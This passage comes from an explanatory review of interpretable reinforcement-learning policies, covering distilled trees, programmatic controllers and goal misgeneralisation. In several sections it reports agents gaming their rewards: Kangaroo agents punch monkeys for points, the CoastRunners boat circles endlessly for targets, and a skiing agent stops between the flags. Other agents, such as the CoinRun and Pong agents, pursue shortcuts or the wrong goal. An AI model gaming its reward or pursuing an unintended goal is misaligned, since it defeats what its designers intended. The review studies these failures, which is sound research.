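else:                          target = 0.40

acceleration =  3.97 * (target - RPM)
             +  0.01 * (sum of target - RPM over the last 5 readings)
             + 48.79 * (previous RPM - RPM)
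```

TrackPos is the car's distance from the middle of the track, on a scale from −1 to 1, and RPM is the engine speed, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first if-else sets a slightly higher target engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle. The next line adds acceleration in proportion to how far the engine is below its target. The line with the sum corrects a persistent shortfall, though its weight is so small that it has very little effect. The last line responds to changes in engine speed, and cuts the acceleration if the engine is already speeding up.

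Suppose the car is in the middle and RPM has held steady at 0.40. The three terms are about 0.159, 0.002 and 0, so the car accelerates gently. If RPM has just risen from 0.39 to 0.40, the last term becomes −0.488 and the total is about −0.33, so the car eases off even though the engine is still below its target. A reader can also see that the policy ignores 27 of the 29 sensors.

A reader of the program may also question whether it needs the if-else, since the middle band covers a thousandth of the track's width and the car may seldom be inside it. The lap times suggest that such branches are sometimes unnecessary. On the easier of two tracks, programs without if statements took 61.60 seconds a lap, against 61.56 with them, but on the harder track the difference was about six seconds.

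Without either the template or the extra situations from the program's own laps, the search found no program in twelve hours that could complete a race. Without the neural teacher, it succeeded only on the easier track, with a lap time of over two minutes. The neural driver was faster than the programs on both tracks, though the programs also completed several tracks they had not been trained on. Verma and colleagues proved some limits on the controller's behaviour, for example that nearly constant engine readings cannot cause a large jump in acceleration. They assumed the programs were readable because of how they were constructed, and did not test whether people could read them.

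### Letting the program and the network improve each other

NDPS copies one fixed network, so its programs inherit the network's failures. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a method called PROPEL, which alternates between the two kinds of policy. It starts from a program π, which may be a crude controller that someone wrote by hand, and adds a small neural correction f:

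h(s) = π(s) + λf(s)

Here λ is a small number that keeps the combined policy h close to the program. Training by reward adjusts f but not π. PROPEL then uses DAgger-style records to search for a new program that copies h, and repeats the cycle. Using a network helps because training by reward makes many tiny adjustments, and a program with if-else statements often has no tiny adjustment that improves it.

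They prove a bound on how far the programs fall short of the best possible one, averaged over T rounds:

average shortfall = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β)

In this formula, ε is the error in copying the combined policy back into a program, σ measures the noise in the training signal, and β measures its bias. More rounds shrink only the 1/T term, so imperfect copying leaves a shortfall that further training cannot remove, but the errors do not accumulate across rounds. The proof assumes that the cost is convex (bowl-shaped) over all the mixed policies, which is a strong assumption for a racing car.

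PROPEL improved substantially on NDPS. Over 25 training runs on G-Track, NDPS had a median lap time of 108 seconds and crashed in 24% of runs, while PROPEL took 94 seconds and crashed in 4%. On the Ruudskogen track, the neural teacher crashed in 68% of runs, as did the NDPS programs that copied it, while PROPEL crashed in 16%. PROPEL started from a hand-written controller that never crashed but took over five minutes a lap on both tracks. When it started from neural policies instead, it also failed on several tracks.

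### Training the tree itself

Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* that a decision tree distilled from a trained network can be arbitrarily worse than the network, and may also be large because it reproduces needless detail. Both problems come from optimising one policy and then using another.

A tree is hard to train directly because its questions have yes-or-no answers. If a tree tests whether the velocity is above 0.10, moving the threshold to 0.11 usually changes no actions, but when it does change one, it changes it completely. Training methods for neural networks rely on small adjustments making the result slightly better or slightly worse. Silva and colleagues, whose user study compared trees with networks, avoided this problem by using "soft" trees, in which each question gives a blend of yes and no. But people find soft trees hard to follow,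 and turning them into ordinary trees afterwards brings back the translation problem.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) describes SYMPOL, in which the policy that collects the reward is always an ordinary decision tree, even during training. For each question in the tree, SYMPOL stores a score and a threshold for every input. The question uses the input with the highest score. To answer it, SYMPOL passes the difference between that input and its threshold through a smooth curve from 0 to 1, then rounds the result to 0 (no) or 1 (yes). A difference of 0.2, for example, gives 0.55, which rounds to 1. The agent acts on the rounded answer, but the training algorithm calculates adjustments to the tree as if the rounding had not happened, using the slope of the smooth curve, so the adjustments are approximate.

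A change to the question at the top of the tree can redirect every state to a different branch, so training is less stable than with a neural network. SYMPOL compensates by collecting more experience between updates as training goes on. It also uses a neural network to estimate how good each state is, but only during training. The trees had room for 255 nodes but averaged about 50 after redundant paths were removed.

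Marton and colleagues compared each policy's score during training with the score of the final readable version. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread. Values above 0.8 count as large. The value was 3.4 for small distilled trees, 2.5 for larger ones, 3.1 for converted soft trees, and −0.02, or practically zero, for SYMPOL.

Direct training avoids the loss from conversion, but a tree may still be poorly suited to the task. In Pendulum, where the best possible return is 0, SYMPOL averaged −323 and the larger distilled trees averaged −854, while an ordinary network averaged −191. In LunarLander, SYMPOL's −57 was the best result for a readable tree, but the network scored 241. Distilled trees did slightly better than SYMPOL on an easier task, a version of MountainCar in which the agent also chooses how hard to push. SYMPOL's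 tree for that task contains the rule from the first MountainCar program, which is to push in the direction the car is already moving.

Marton and colleagues also show how reading such a tree can reveal a policy's weakness. In a small grid world, an agent trained with SYMPOL had to avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the same corner. It succeeded every time. Its tree showed that it had merely learned to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty cell on its left, which amounts to following a wall. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had expected from the tree.

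Topin and colleagues found another way to train a tree by reward. They add extra actions to the task, each of which tests one input against a threshold and carries a small penalty. The network that chooses the actions receives only the answers so far, not the state. For example, one test might narrow a velocity from between 0 and 1 to between 0 and 0.5. Taking a real action erases the answers, and the testing starts again. Because the same answers always lead to the same next step, the network's behaviour is exactly a decision tree, which a short procedure can write out. The method makes learning harder, and Marton and colleagues say this limits it to very simple tasks.

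### Cutting a tree down after training

If a tree is too large to read in practice, a researcher can prune it. Ringer and Tokic propose a procedure that checks how every cut affects the return. It runs the policy and counts how often it uses each node. It then removes a batch of the least-used nodes, merges any neighbouring leaves that now give the same action, and runs the smaller tree. If the return is acceptable, the procedure keeps the cut and records it in a log that anyone can inspect. If not, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, until it has identified the nodes that the policy needs.

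Ringer and Tokic call the check a non-inferiority test, by which they mean a threshold on the measured return, not the statistical test that the term refers to in medicine. The threshold depends on the return of the original tree, the return after the previous cut, a tolerance for each step and an absolute floor. Suppose the original tree returns 200, each cut may lower the return by up to 10, and the floor is 160. The first cut must leave a return of at least 190. If it leaves 192, the next must leave at least 182, and so on down to 160. These small losses can add up to a fifth of the original return.

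For cart pole, one step of the procedure reduced a tree from eight leaves to six without loss. The results for LunarLanderContinuous, a task in which the agent controls a spacecraft's engines, are less tidy:

| Leaves | Average return | Share of teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 33 | 194.1 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 63.9% |

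The tree with 32 leaves keeps an impressive 78% of the teacher's return at about 3% of the original size. But it also beats trees with 31, 33 and 116 leaves, and the returns are very noisy, with a reported spread of 91 to 164 around these averages. Choosing the best-scoring tree from such a list therefore partly selects for luck. Testing the chosen tree on new episodes would give a better estimate of how much of the teacher's return it keeps.

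Counting visits also conflicts with the idea behind VIPER, that rare states may matter most. The return check protects a rare but crucial branch only if the situation comes up in the test runs. A branch for an emergency that never occurs in those runs has a count of zero, so it is among the first to be removed, and the return stays the same. Ringer and Tokic measured readability by the number of leaves and did not test it on people. They acknowledge that a larger tree with clear questions may be easier to understand than a smaller one.

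### A program for scheduling factory work

Factories face a problem called job shop scheduling. Each job is a series of operations on particular machines, every machine can handle one operation at a time, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as soon as possible. Many factories use simple dispatching rules, such as "shortest processing time first". Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, present ProRL, which learns a program that switches between five such rules. Its inputs are five summary measures, such as the share of machines that are free. One of the programs it found is:

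```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    most work remaining first
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    least operations remaining first
else:
    shortest processing time first
```

AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. LD, JD and ST measure the balance of the machines' load, the jobs' remaining time and the shortest remaining operation times.

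ProRL needs no neural teacher. It makes random changes to the program's structure, tunes the numbers in each variant, and keeps the best result as the basis for the next round. It tunes these numbers with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical estimate of how the return depends on them and uses that estimate to choose which values to try next. Hu and colleagues limit programs to a depth of four because deeper ones, though they can perform better, are harder to understand.

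On a standard set of problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, ProRL's schedules took 9.1% longer than the best ones known. Schedules from a neural network choosing among the same five rules took 17.0% longer, and those from the best single rule for each problem took 17.7% longer. With 100 jobs and 20 machines, the figures were 1.0%, 7.1% and 7.7%. A conventional solver given an hour per problem produced schedules that were 0.02% longer than the best known on the small problems and 3.9% longer on the large ones. After 100 practice schedules, which took about 50 seconds, ProRL already did better than the network, whose training took more than an hour.

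ProRL trained afresh on each problem, so these figures measure how well it can fit a program to a known list of jobs. They do not show that the same program would schedule a new list equally well.

The program is also harder to understand than it looks. If all five measures are 0.5, the first condition comes to 0.235, and the policy picks "most work remaining". If ST rises to 0.7, the first condition drops below zero, the second comes to 0.307, and the policy switches to "least operations remaining". This is easy to trace with a calculator, but it is much harder to explain why a rise in ST should favour jobs with few operations left. In a program with four full levels, the conditions would contain 90 numbers. To show that the program is readable, Hu and colleagues had ChatGPT-4.1 explain it, which is weaker evidence than a test with factory planners would be.

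### What each method needs beforehand

| Method | What has to exist first |
|---|---|
| VIPER | A trained teacher that gives an action for any state, with action values or probabilities; for proofs about outcomes, a model of how the task responds |
| NDPS | A trained teacher, a small programming language and a template for the program |
| PROPEL | A programming language and, in practice, a simple controller that already works |
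| SYMPOL | A limit on tree depth and a simulator for training |
| Pruning by return | A tree that already performs well, a simulator for testing each cut, and limits on the acceptable loss |
| ProRL | Summary measures, dispatching rules that already work, and a depth limit |

Each of them also needs inputs that mean something to the reader. The kart controller that Ross and colleagues trained is a single weighted sum, like the readable MountainCar policy, but its inputs are the colour values of a 25-by-19-pixel image. It therefore has 1,425 weights, and nobody can tell from the weight on one pixel's blue value how the kart will steer.

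Researchers therefore usually supply the meaning themselves. VIPER's tree for Pong used seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle, and NDPS used named sensors. For Atari games, Kohler and colleagues took the coordinates of objects directly from the game's memory. They also removed inputs that never change, which reduced the number of inputs in Seaquest from 172 to 54. Concept-bottleneck agents pass the image through a layer of named concepts before choosing an action.

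Bastani and colleagues consider it reasonable to require such inputs in safety-critical systems, since most proofs already need a model of the task in the same terms. A robot with only a camera can't read positions and speeds from game memory, so it normally needs another neural network to extract them from its images. If that network labels a shadow as an obstacle, the tree will steer the robot around the shadow, and a person who reads the tree will find nothing wrong with it.

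## Why can a policy with the best score fail after a small change?

In the video game Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down to return a ball. Neural networks learned to beat the built-in opponent years ago, and researchers still use the game as an easy test. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) read a decision tree and found that high-scoring Pong agents depended on the wrong object, the opponent's paddle.

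### A Pong agent that followed its opponent

The agents they built, called SCoBots (short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), choose an action in three stages:

1. An object extractor turns each frame of the game into a list of objects, with their positions, sizes and colours.
2. A fixed set of functions computes relations from the list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
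3. An action selector chooses the action from these relations.

The researchers first train the selector as a small neural network, using reward, and then distil it into a decision tree with VIPER. Every question in the tree is about a quantity with a plain name. In a skiing game, for example, the agent steers right if the horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. For these experiments, the researchers took the objects from the game's memory instead of training a network to find them in the picture.

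A game of Pong goes to 21 points, and the score is the margin of victory. SCoBots won by 17.2 points on average and ordinary neural networks with the same amount of training won by 16.4, while the human reference score is 14.6. The SCoBots tree had a fault that can't be seen in these scores. It based its decisions on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball.

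This works because the opponent's program makes its paddle follow the ball, with a short delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the two heights at every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 99.6%. A rough calculation shows how useful that is to the agent. If the ball's height varies evenly over the 156 pixels that the agent's paddle can cover, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels. A correlation of 0.996 leaves a typical error of

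45 × √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels

when someone predicts the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. The agent's own paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it can usually meet the ball without using the ball's position at all. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more dependable cue. In the terms of machine learning, the opponent's paddle is a shortcut: it predicts the right action in training, although the task is about the ball.

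To test this, the researchers needed versions of Pong in which the shortcut no longer works. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), a collection of modified Atari games, already included two. In one, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In the other, it stops moving once it has returned the ball. With the opponent invisible, both the SCoBots and the neural networks fell to the level of random play, which loses by about 20.7 points.

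The tree explains why the SCoBots collapse, but the networks' collapse is harder to interpret because a network may also fail when a picture looks unlike anything in its training. The version with the motionless opponent is a cleaner test, since every object stays in view and only the link between the paddle and the ball disappears.

Before these tests, the networks had seemed to be using the right information because importance maps highlighted both paddles and the ball. The maps show where the influential pixels are, but not how a network uses them or whether it could still play if one of the objects disappeared. A viewer could easily take the maps as a sign of good play, because a skilled player watches the ball and aims away from the opponent.

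Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training SCoBots on what was left. These agents won the original game by 17.5 points, slightly more than the earlier SCoBots, though the difference was well within the variation between runs. They could also play when the opponent was invisible, because they had learned to return steep shots that are hard to catch. Since the two kinds of SCoBot had practically the same score in training, a developer who compared only scores would have had no reason to choose the one that still worked after the change.

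Removing an input is a drastic fix, because an agent that cannot see its opponent also can't learn to aim away from it. The researchers also tried a less drastic one, an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, and report that agents with this reward did not rely on the opponent either. Both fixes required a person who could see the fault in the tree because they knew that the ball matters in Pong and that the opponent's position should not decide where the paddle goes.

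### When the reward is at fault

Agents in another Atari game, Kangaroo, failed in a way that looks similar but has a different cause. According to the game's documentation, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey captive. But the game also gives points for punching monkeys, and Delfosse and colleagues report that this can earn a higher total than climbing. Their agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch them.

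The Pong agent had a good reward function but learned a bad rule for earning reward. Its return collapsed when the opponent disappeared, so a test under those conditions would have revealed the problem. In Kangaroo, the agent fails to rescue the joey even during training, but its return doesn't reveal the failure. Adding more varied levels or removing a misleading input would not help, because the agent would still get more points for punching than for rescuing the joey.

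The researchers fixed this by adding a small reward at each step for moving upwards and for moving along each floor towards the next ladder. SCoBots trained with this reward completed the level every time and scored 4,050 on average, compared with 2,777 without it. If those scores are the game's own points, the agents on the bottom floor were earning less than they could have, so Kangaroo may partly be a case of an agent sticking to an easy source of reward.

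*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a cleaner example from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The developers wanted an agent that would win races, but they trained it on the game's score, which comes from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

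Corrected rewards can go wrong in the same way. In the skiing game, the agent has to pass between pairs of flags, but it receives the large reward for doing so only at the end of the run. Delfosse and colleagues therefore added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between them and stay there. They then added a reward for speed, and the average score rose from about −23,000 to −6,500, not far from the human score of −4,300.

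### Easier games that agents play worse

The Pong result could be peculiar to that game, whose opponent tracks the ball. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for the same weakness across many games. They used HackAtari to modify games in ways that should make them easier, or at least no harder. For example, they removed the dangers from Kangaroo and kept Pong's opponent still. Agents trained on the original game then played the modified version without further training.

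Testing an agent on an easier version of a game avoids a common problem with robustness tests. If researchers make the game harder and the agent's score drops, the added difficulty alone may explain the drop. An agent that has learned the task should do at least as well on the easier version as it did on the original.

The researchers tested agents on 17 games and people on 15. According to the paper's appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions. The main text gives 134 participants without explaining the number, so 128 is the figure to use.

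People improved on 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, a method for training neural networks by reward, lost more than half of its performance on 10. SCoBots lost 20% overall, and less than 30% on nine games. Their drop is much smaller than IMPALA's, but people generally improved under the same changes, so SCoBots evidently learn shortcuts too.

The contrast with people is strong evidence that the changes made most of the games easier. It is weaker evidence about why people adapt, because people already know what balls, ladders and enemies are. Each agent had experienced only one version of one game, which gave it no way to distinguish the task from cues that happened to accompany it. The paper's title is also broader than its evidence, which concerns agents trained on individual Atari games.

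SCoBots receive a list of objects, while IMPALA receives pictures, so a change in the game's appearance may not alter the input to SCoBots. Their final policy is also a tree. Because both the input and the form of the policy differ, the comparison cannot show how much of SCoBots' advantage comes from having a readable policy.

A physical machine can introduce small, unintended changes. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot for under $1,000 that learns to play Atari games in the real world. They found that even small differences between training and deployment conditions could significantly reduce a policy's performance, and they recommend letting the robot keep learning on the device.

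### Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal

After a change, some agents stop acting competently, while others keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the second failure goal misgeneralisation. They consider it potentially more dangerous than the first, because an incompetent agent can cause only accidents, while a competent one can use its abilities to reach a very bad outcome.

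Langosco and colleagues' best-known example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. In training, the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

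A program generated the levels at random, so the agent practised on many different obstacles and learned to run and jump well anywhere. But it could not learn that the coin was the goal, because in every level going to the coin and going right led to the same place. When the researchers put the coin in a random position in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test.

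Saying that the agent pursued a "goal" involves some interpretation. It might have been running towards a tall wall rather than simply to the right. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments to separate these explanations, and the results favoured "move right". The coin still had some influence on the agent, which missed it less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible.

They produced the same kind of failure with other cues:

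- In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent continued to go to that corner after the cheese had moved. Even when the cheese varied within a small region near the corner in training, the agent still used the location as a guide.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour more than the shape.
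- An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys by two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent typically collected every key before it opened the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

The agent that collected keys had learned to value them, though they were only a means to the reward. Collecting every key was a good strategy while keys were scarce.

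Pong fits this pattern if the opponent is visible but motionless. An agent that keeps its paddle level with the opponent's still follows its rule accurately, but the rule no longer brings the paddle to the ball. If the opponent disappears, the failure is closer to the other kind, because the agent loses the information its rule needs.

### How a near-optimal policy can have the wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary training permits this failure. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese in a maze and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner has an average return of about 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, so it counts as near-optimal if the allowed shortfall is 1% or more. If the cheese is somewhere else in 90%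 of later mazes, the same policy's average return falls to about 0.1.

The theorem states this in general terms. Scale all returns to lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the wrong goal call for different behaviour. A policy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most α in training, since it can lose at most 1 in each of those levels and loses nothing elsewhere. So if the training method accepts any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may accept this one. Now let β be the share of such levels in use, and suppose that the wrong goal can cost more than C in each of them. Then there is an acceptable policy whose shortfall in use is greater than

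β × C

In the example, β is 0.9 and C can be anything below 1, so the shortfall can be as large as about 0.9.

The theorem shows what can happen, but not how often it does. The CoinRun agents changed their behaviour when 2% of levels had a displaced coin, even though ignoring the coin would have reduced their return by at most 2%, so real training evidently does not choose at random among near-optimal policies.

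Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend a different objective, minimax expected regret. A policy's regret in a given maze is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets. The mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 in most mazes and 1 in the others. Ordinary training averages regret over a fixed mix of mazes, so the rare failures barely affect the result. Under minimax expected regret, an adversary chooses the mix that makes the average regret as large as possible, and the policy learns to keep that average low. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary gives it mazes with the cheese away from the corner until it learns to look for the cheese.

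A policy whose regret is within ε of the best is provably within ε of the best return on any mix of the available mazes. This guarantee assumes that training can produce the mazes that separate the two goals and that the reward is correct in them. It would not help in Kangaroo, because regret would be measured in the same misleading points.

In grid-world experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly sampled levels. They still sometimes produced policies with the wrong goal, though the more advanced methods did so less often. These methods only approximate the adversary in the theorem, and may fail to find the levels that reveal a wrong goal.

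### Which goal does an agent learn?

If several goals would earn the same return in training, it would help to know in advance which one an agent will adopt. Brown and Young (2026) studied this with 108 agents in small mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most were then trained again with a different object. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes for each pair.

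Training had never required the agents to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young tested for consistency by giving each object a score, much like a chess rating, so that

P(agent chooses A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is a curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The predictions named the object that the agent reached more often in about 90% of cases. The agents therefore had something close to a consistent ranking, even over objects they had never met.

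Shape usually influenced the rankings more than colour, and the cross was the most influential shape. Langosco's agent had followed colour when it preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The objects and mazes differed, so the two results are compatible, but they show that it is risky to use a general rule such as "networks prefer colour" to predict which cue an agent will follow.

The order of training also mattered. Agents kept their preferences from the first stage after the second, even when the new object shared neither colour nor shape with the old one. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new object's other feature. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then on red rings would tend to learn less about the ring shape than one that had not already learned to pursue red things. Two agents can therefore do equally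 well on their latest task but respond differently to a new situation because of their earlier training.

Brown and Young also built a model with a few parameters that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, and it worked for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. This makes the choice of goal seem less accidental than the CoinRun result alone suggests. However, all the evidence comes from deliberately simple mazes in which the researchers knew every feature that could serve as a goal, whereas in Pong nobody had listed the opponent's paddle as a candidate.

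### Identical taxis that failed at different times

An observer who saw the CoinRun agent ignore a misplaced coin might question its behaviour. But Gross and colleagues found 82 taxi networks that behaved identically over five jobs, so watching them on those jobs would not show that they differed internally.

The researchers describe this as a form of the Rashomon effect, a term that the statistician Leo Breiman used for models that fit the same data equally well but rely on different variables. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Under the researchers' definition, policies show the effect if they learned from the same data, behave identically on the task, and differ internally by some chosen measure. Here the measure was the ranking of the inputs by their influence on the network's output.

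Gross and colleagues took five networks that met these conditions and asked them to complete more jobs. They also tested a majority vote, in which all five choose an action in each situation and the taxi takes the most popular one. The table gives the probability of finishing all the jobs:

| | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
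| Network 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the five | 1 | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.046 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The verification program computed these probabilities exactly, so luck in the test runs cannot explain the differences. One likely reason for the failures is that the networks take the number of completed jobs as an input. With a longer list of jobs, a network has to drive when that number is higher than in any working situation it learned from, and the networks' different weights lead them to respond differently to the unfamiliar value.

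At seven jobs, the vote succeeds every time, although two of the five networks never finish and a third rarely does. This can happen if the networks make mistakes in different situations, so that most of them are right at any moment. Suppose five networks choose between two actions, and each independently picks the right one with probability 0.8. The probability that at least three are right is 0.94. Over ten such choices in a row, a single network gets them all right about 11% of the time, compared with about 55% for the vote.

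By the same arithmetic, voting lowers the chance of a right answer when most of the networks are wrong. If each is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.32. At eight jobs, network 2 still finishes in 23% of cases, but the vote never does, presumably because the other four networks outvote it on the decisions that matter. A taxi company that picked one of the five at random would do slightly better, finishing in 4.6% of cases on average.

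Network 2 does at least as well as the vote at every length. But its record on five jobs is the same as the others', so the company could not have identified it by watching. The vote is a reasonable choice for someone who can't tell the networks apart and expects only a modest change. It is uncertain how far this holds for other groups, because the experiment covers only one group of five in one environment.

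The researchers also constructed what they call a permissive policy, which allows every action that at least one of the five networks would choose in a given situation. If four would drive north and one east, it allows both. They report a 100% success rate for this policy at every length up to ten jobs. This figure is not the performance of a taxi, though it is easy to misread it that way.

A permissive policy lists the allowed actions but doesn't choose among them. The 100% means that the verification program searched the possibilities and found that some way of choosing completes all the jobs with certainty. A taxi that chose badly from the same list could fail every time, even at seven jobs, because the list includes every action network 1 would take, and network 1 never finishes seven. So the 100% is a best case, and someone still has to extract the successful policy before a taxi can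 use it.

This search needs an exact model of the taxi's world, including the new number of jobs. With such a model, one could in principle compute an optimal policy directly, which is how Gross and colleagues obtained the policy that the networks copied. Limiting the search to actions suggested by the five networks reduces the number of situations from 72,064 to 6,209 and the number of possible moves between them from 335,544 to 12,149. This could help when the full model is too large for a computer's memory, provided that the networks' combined suggestions still include a successful policy.

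## Do readable policies earn less, and do they cope better with change?

A developer who replaces a neural network with a tree or a program may give up some reward. The programs that NDPS found for driving a racing car were slower than their neural teacher, and SYMPOL's trees did far worse than a network in LunarLander. Many researchers accept such losses because they expect simple rules to cope better when conditions change. Both the loss of reward and the ability to cope with change depend heavily on the task and on other differences between the policies.

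### Forty thousand small policies

In 2025, Kohler and colleagues measured the loss in reward from using simpler policies across 16 tasks. They distilled networks trained by others into roughly 40,000 smaller policies: about 35,000 for classic control tasks such as MountainCar, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. Some were linear policies, which compute one weighted sum per action, like the readable MountainCar rule. Others were decision trees, small neural networks or "oblique" trees, which branch on weighted sums of the inputs.

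The researchers estimated simulatability with two proxies instead of testing the policies on people. The time a computer takes to choose one action represents the effort of working out a decision by hand, and the policy's size in bytes represents the effort of reading all of it.

Before measuring anything, they rewrote every policy as a plain Python program that does one operation after another. They call this "unfolding", and the MountainCar program with its three visible scores is an example. Without unfolding, policies of the same kind got almost identical measurements even when one had many more parameters than another, because software libraries hide how much computation each policy does.

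Speed and size can rank the same policies differently. For a task with eight inputs and four actions, such as LunarLander, a network with two hidden layers of four units needs 64 multiplications to choose each action but has only 76 parameters. A balanced tree with 128 leaves needs just seven comparisons per action, but someone reading the whole tree has to read 127 of them. In the experiments, trees were generally faster than networks, while networks could be smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters.

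For each task, Kohler and colleagues picked the best policy of each kind and ran it for 100 new episodes. In LunarLander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and a small neural network gave the best balance on both measures. In this version of Pong, which has 20 inputs, a tree gave the best balance. None of the simple policies reached the score of 2,000 that the researchers required to solve Seaquest, which has 180 inputs.

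They also found that policies above a certain complexity did not solve Pong. They suggest that simplicity can act as regularisation, stopping a policy from fitting accidental details of its training data. But the teacher, a much larger network, played Pong well, so complexity alone cannot explain the failures. All the small networks learned with the same default settings, and some may have been poor copies of the teacher.

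The number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be. In a statistical model of the results, it accounted for 81% of the predictive importance for run time and 36% for size. This is partly because a linear policy or an ordinary network needs at least one weight for every input. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because there were only 16 tasks.

### What run time and file size leave out

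Kohler and colleagues compared their measurements with earlier user studies instead of running a new test with people. Those studies had found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. Run time agreed with those studies, but size did not always. They also timed a program that checks properties of neural networks, and the checks took exponentially less time as the networks became simpler by their measures. Faster checks are useful to an engineer who needs a proof, but they don't measure how well people understand the networks.

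Neither measure accounts for what the inputs mean, so a policy with unexplained inputs can score as well on both as one with familiar inputs. Multiplying by −30.830 is also about as easy for a computer as comparing two numbers, but it is harder for people. The evaluation is therefore good evidence about which policies are computationally simple, but whether people would rank them in the same order is still unknown.

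The researchers mention two more gaps. They did not study policies in which most weights are zero, which could be much faster to work through. An operator may also need to follow a policy through a whole episode, so one with easy individual decisions could still be tiring to check if its episodes are long.

### Cautious drivers on new tracks

Several studies have reported that policies written as programs keep working in new conditions where neural networks fail. This would be a strong argument for readable policies if the programs kept working because of their form. The comparison between SCoBots and IMPALA in altered Atari games could not show whether form was the reason, because the two agents received different inputs.

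Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, re-examined some of the best-known results. They kept the policies as neural networks but trained them differently. If a network trained this way copes with the new conditions, then a policy does not have to be a program to do so.

One of these results came from the racing simulator TORCS, where NDPS programs finished unfamiliar tracks and networks crashed. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs did better because they drove more slowly. The reward at each moment was

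β·v·cos θ − |v·sin θ| − v·|d|

where v is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the middle. The original networks trained with β = 1, and the new ones with β = 0.5. Every term contains v, so driving faster pays only while β·cos θ is greater than |sin θ| + |d|. For a car in the middle of the track, this holds for angles up to 45° when β is 1, but only up to about 27° when β is 0.5. The lower value gives the network a reason to slow down much sooner when it is pointing the wrong way.

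The table shows lap times in minutes and seconds. Each percentage is the share of cautious networks that finished the new track, counting only those that had learned to finish the training track.

| Track | Program (NDPS) | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
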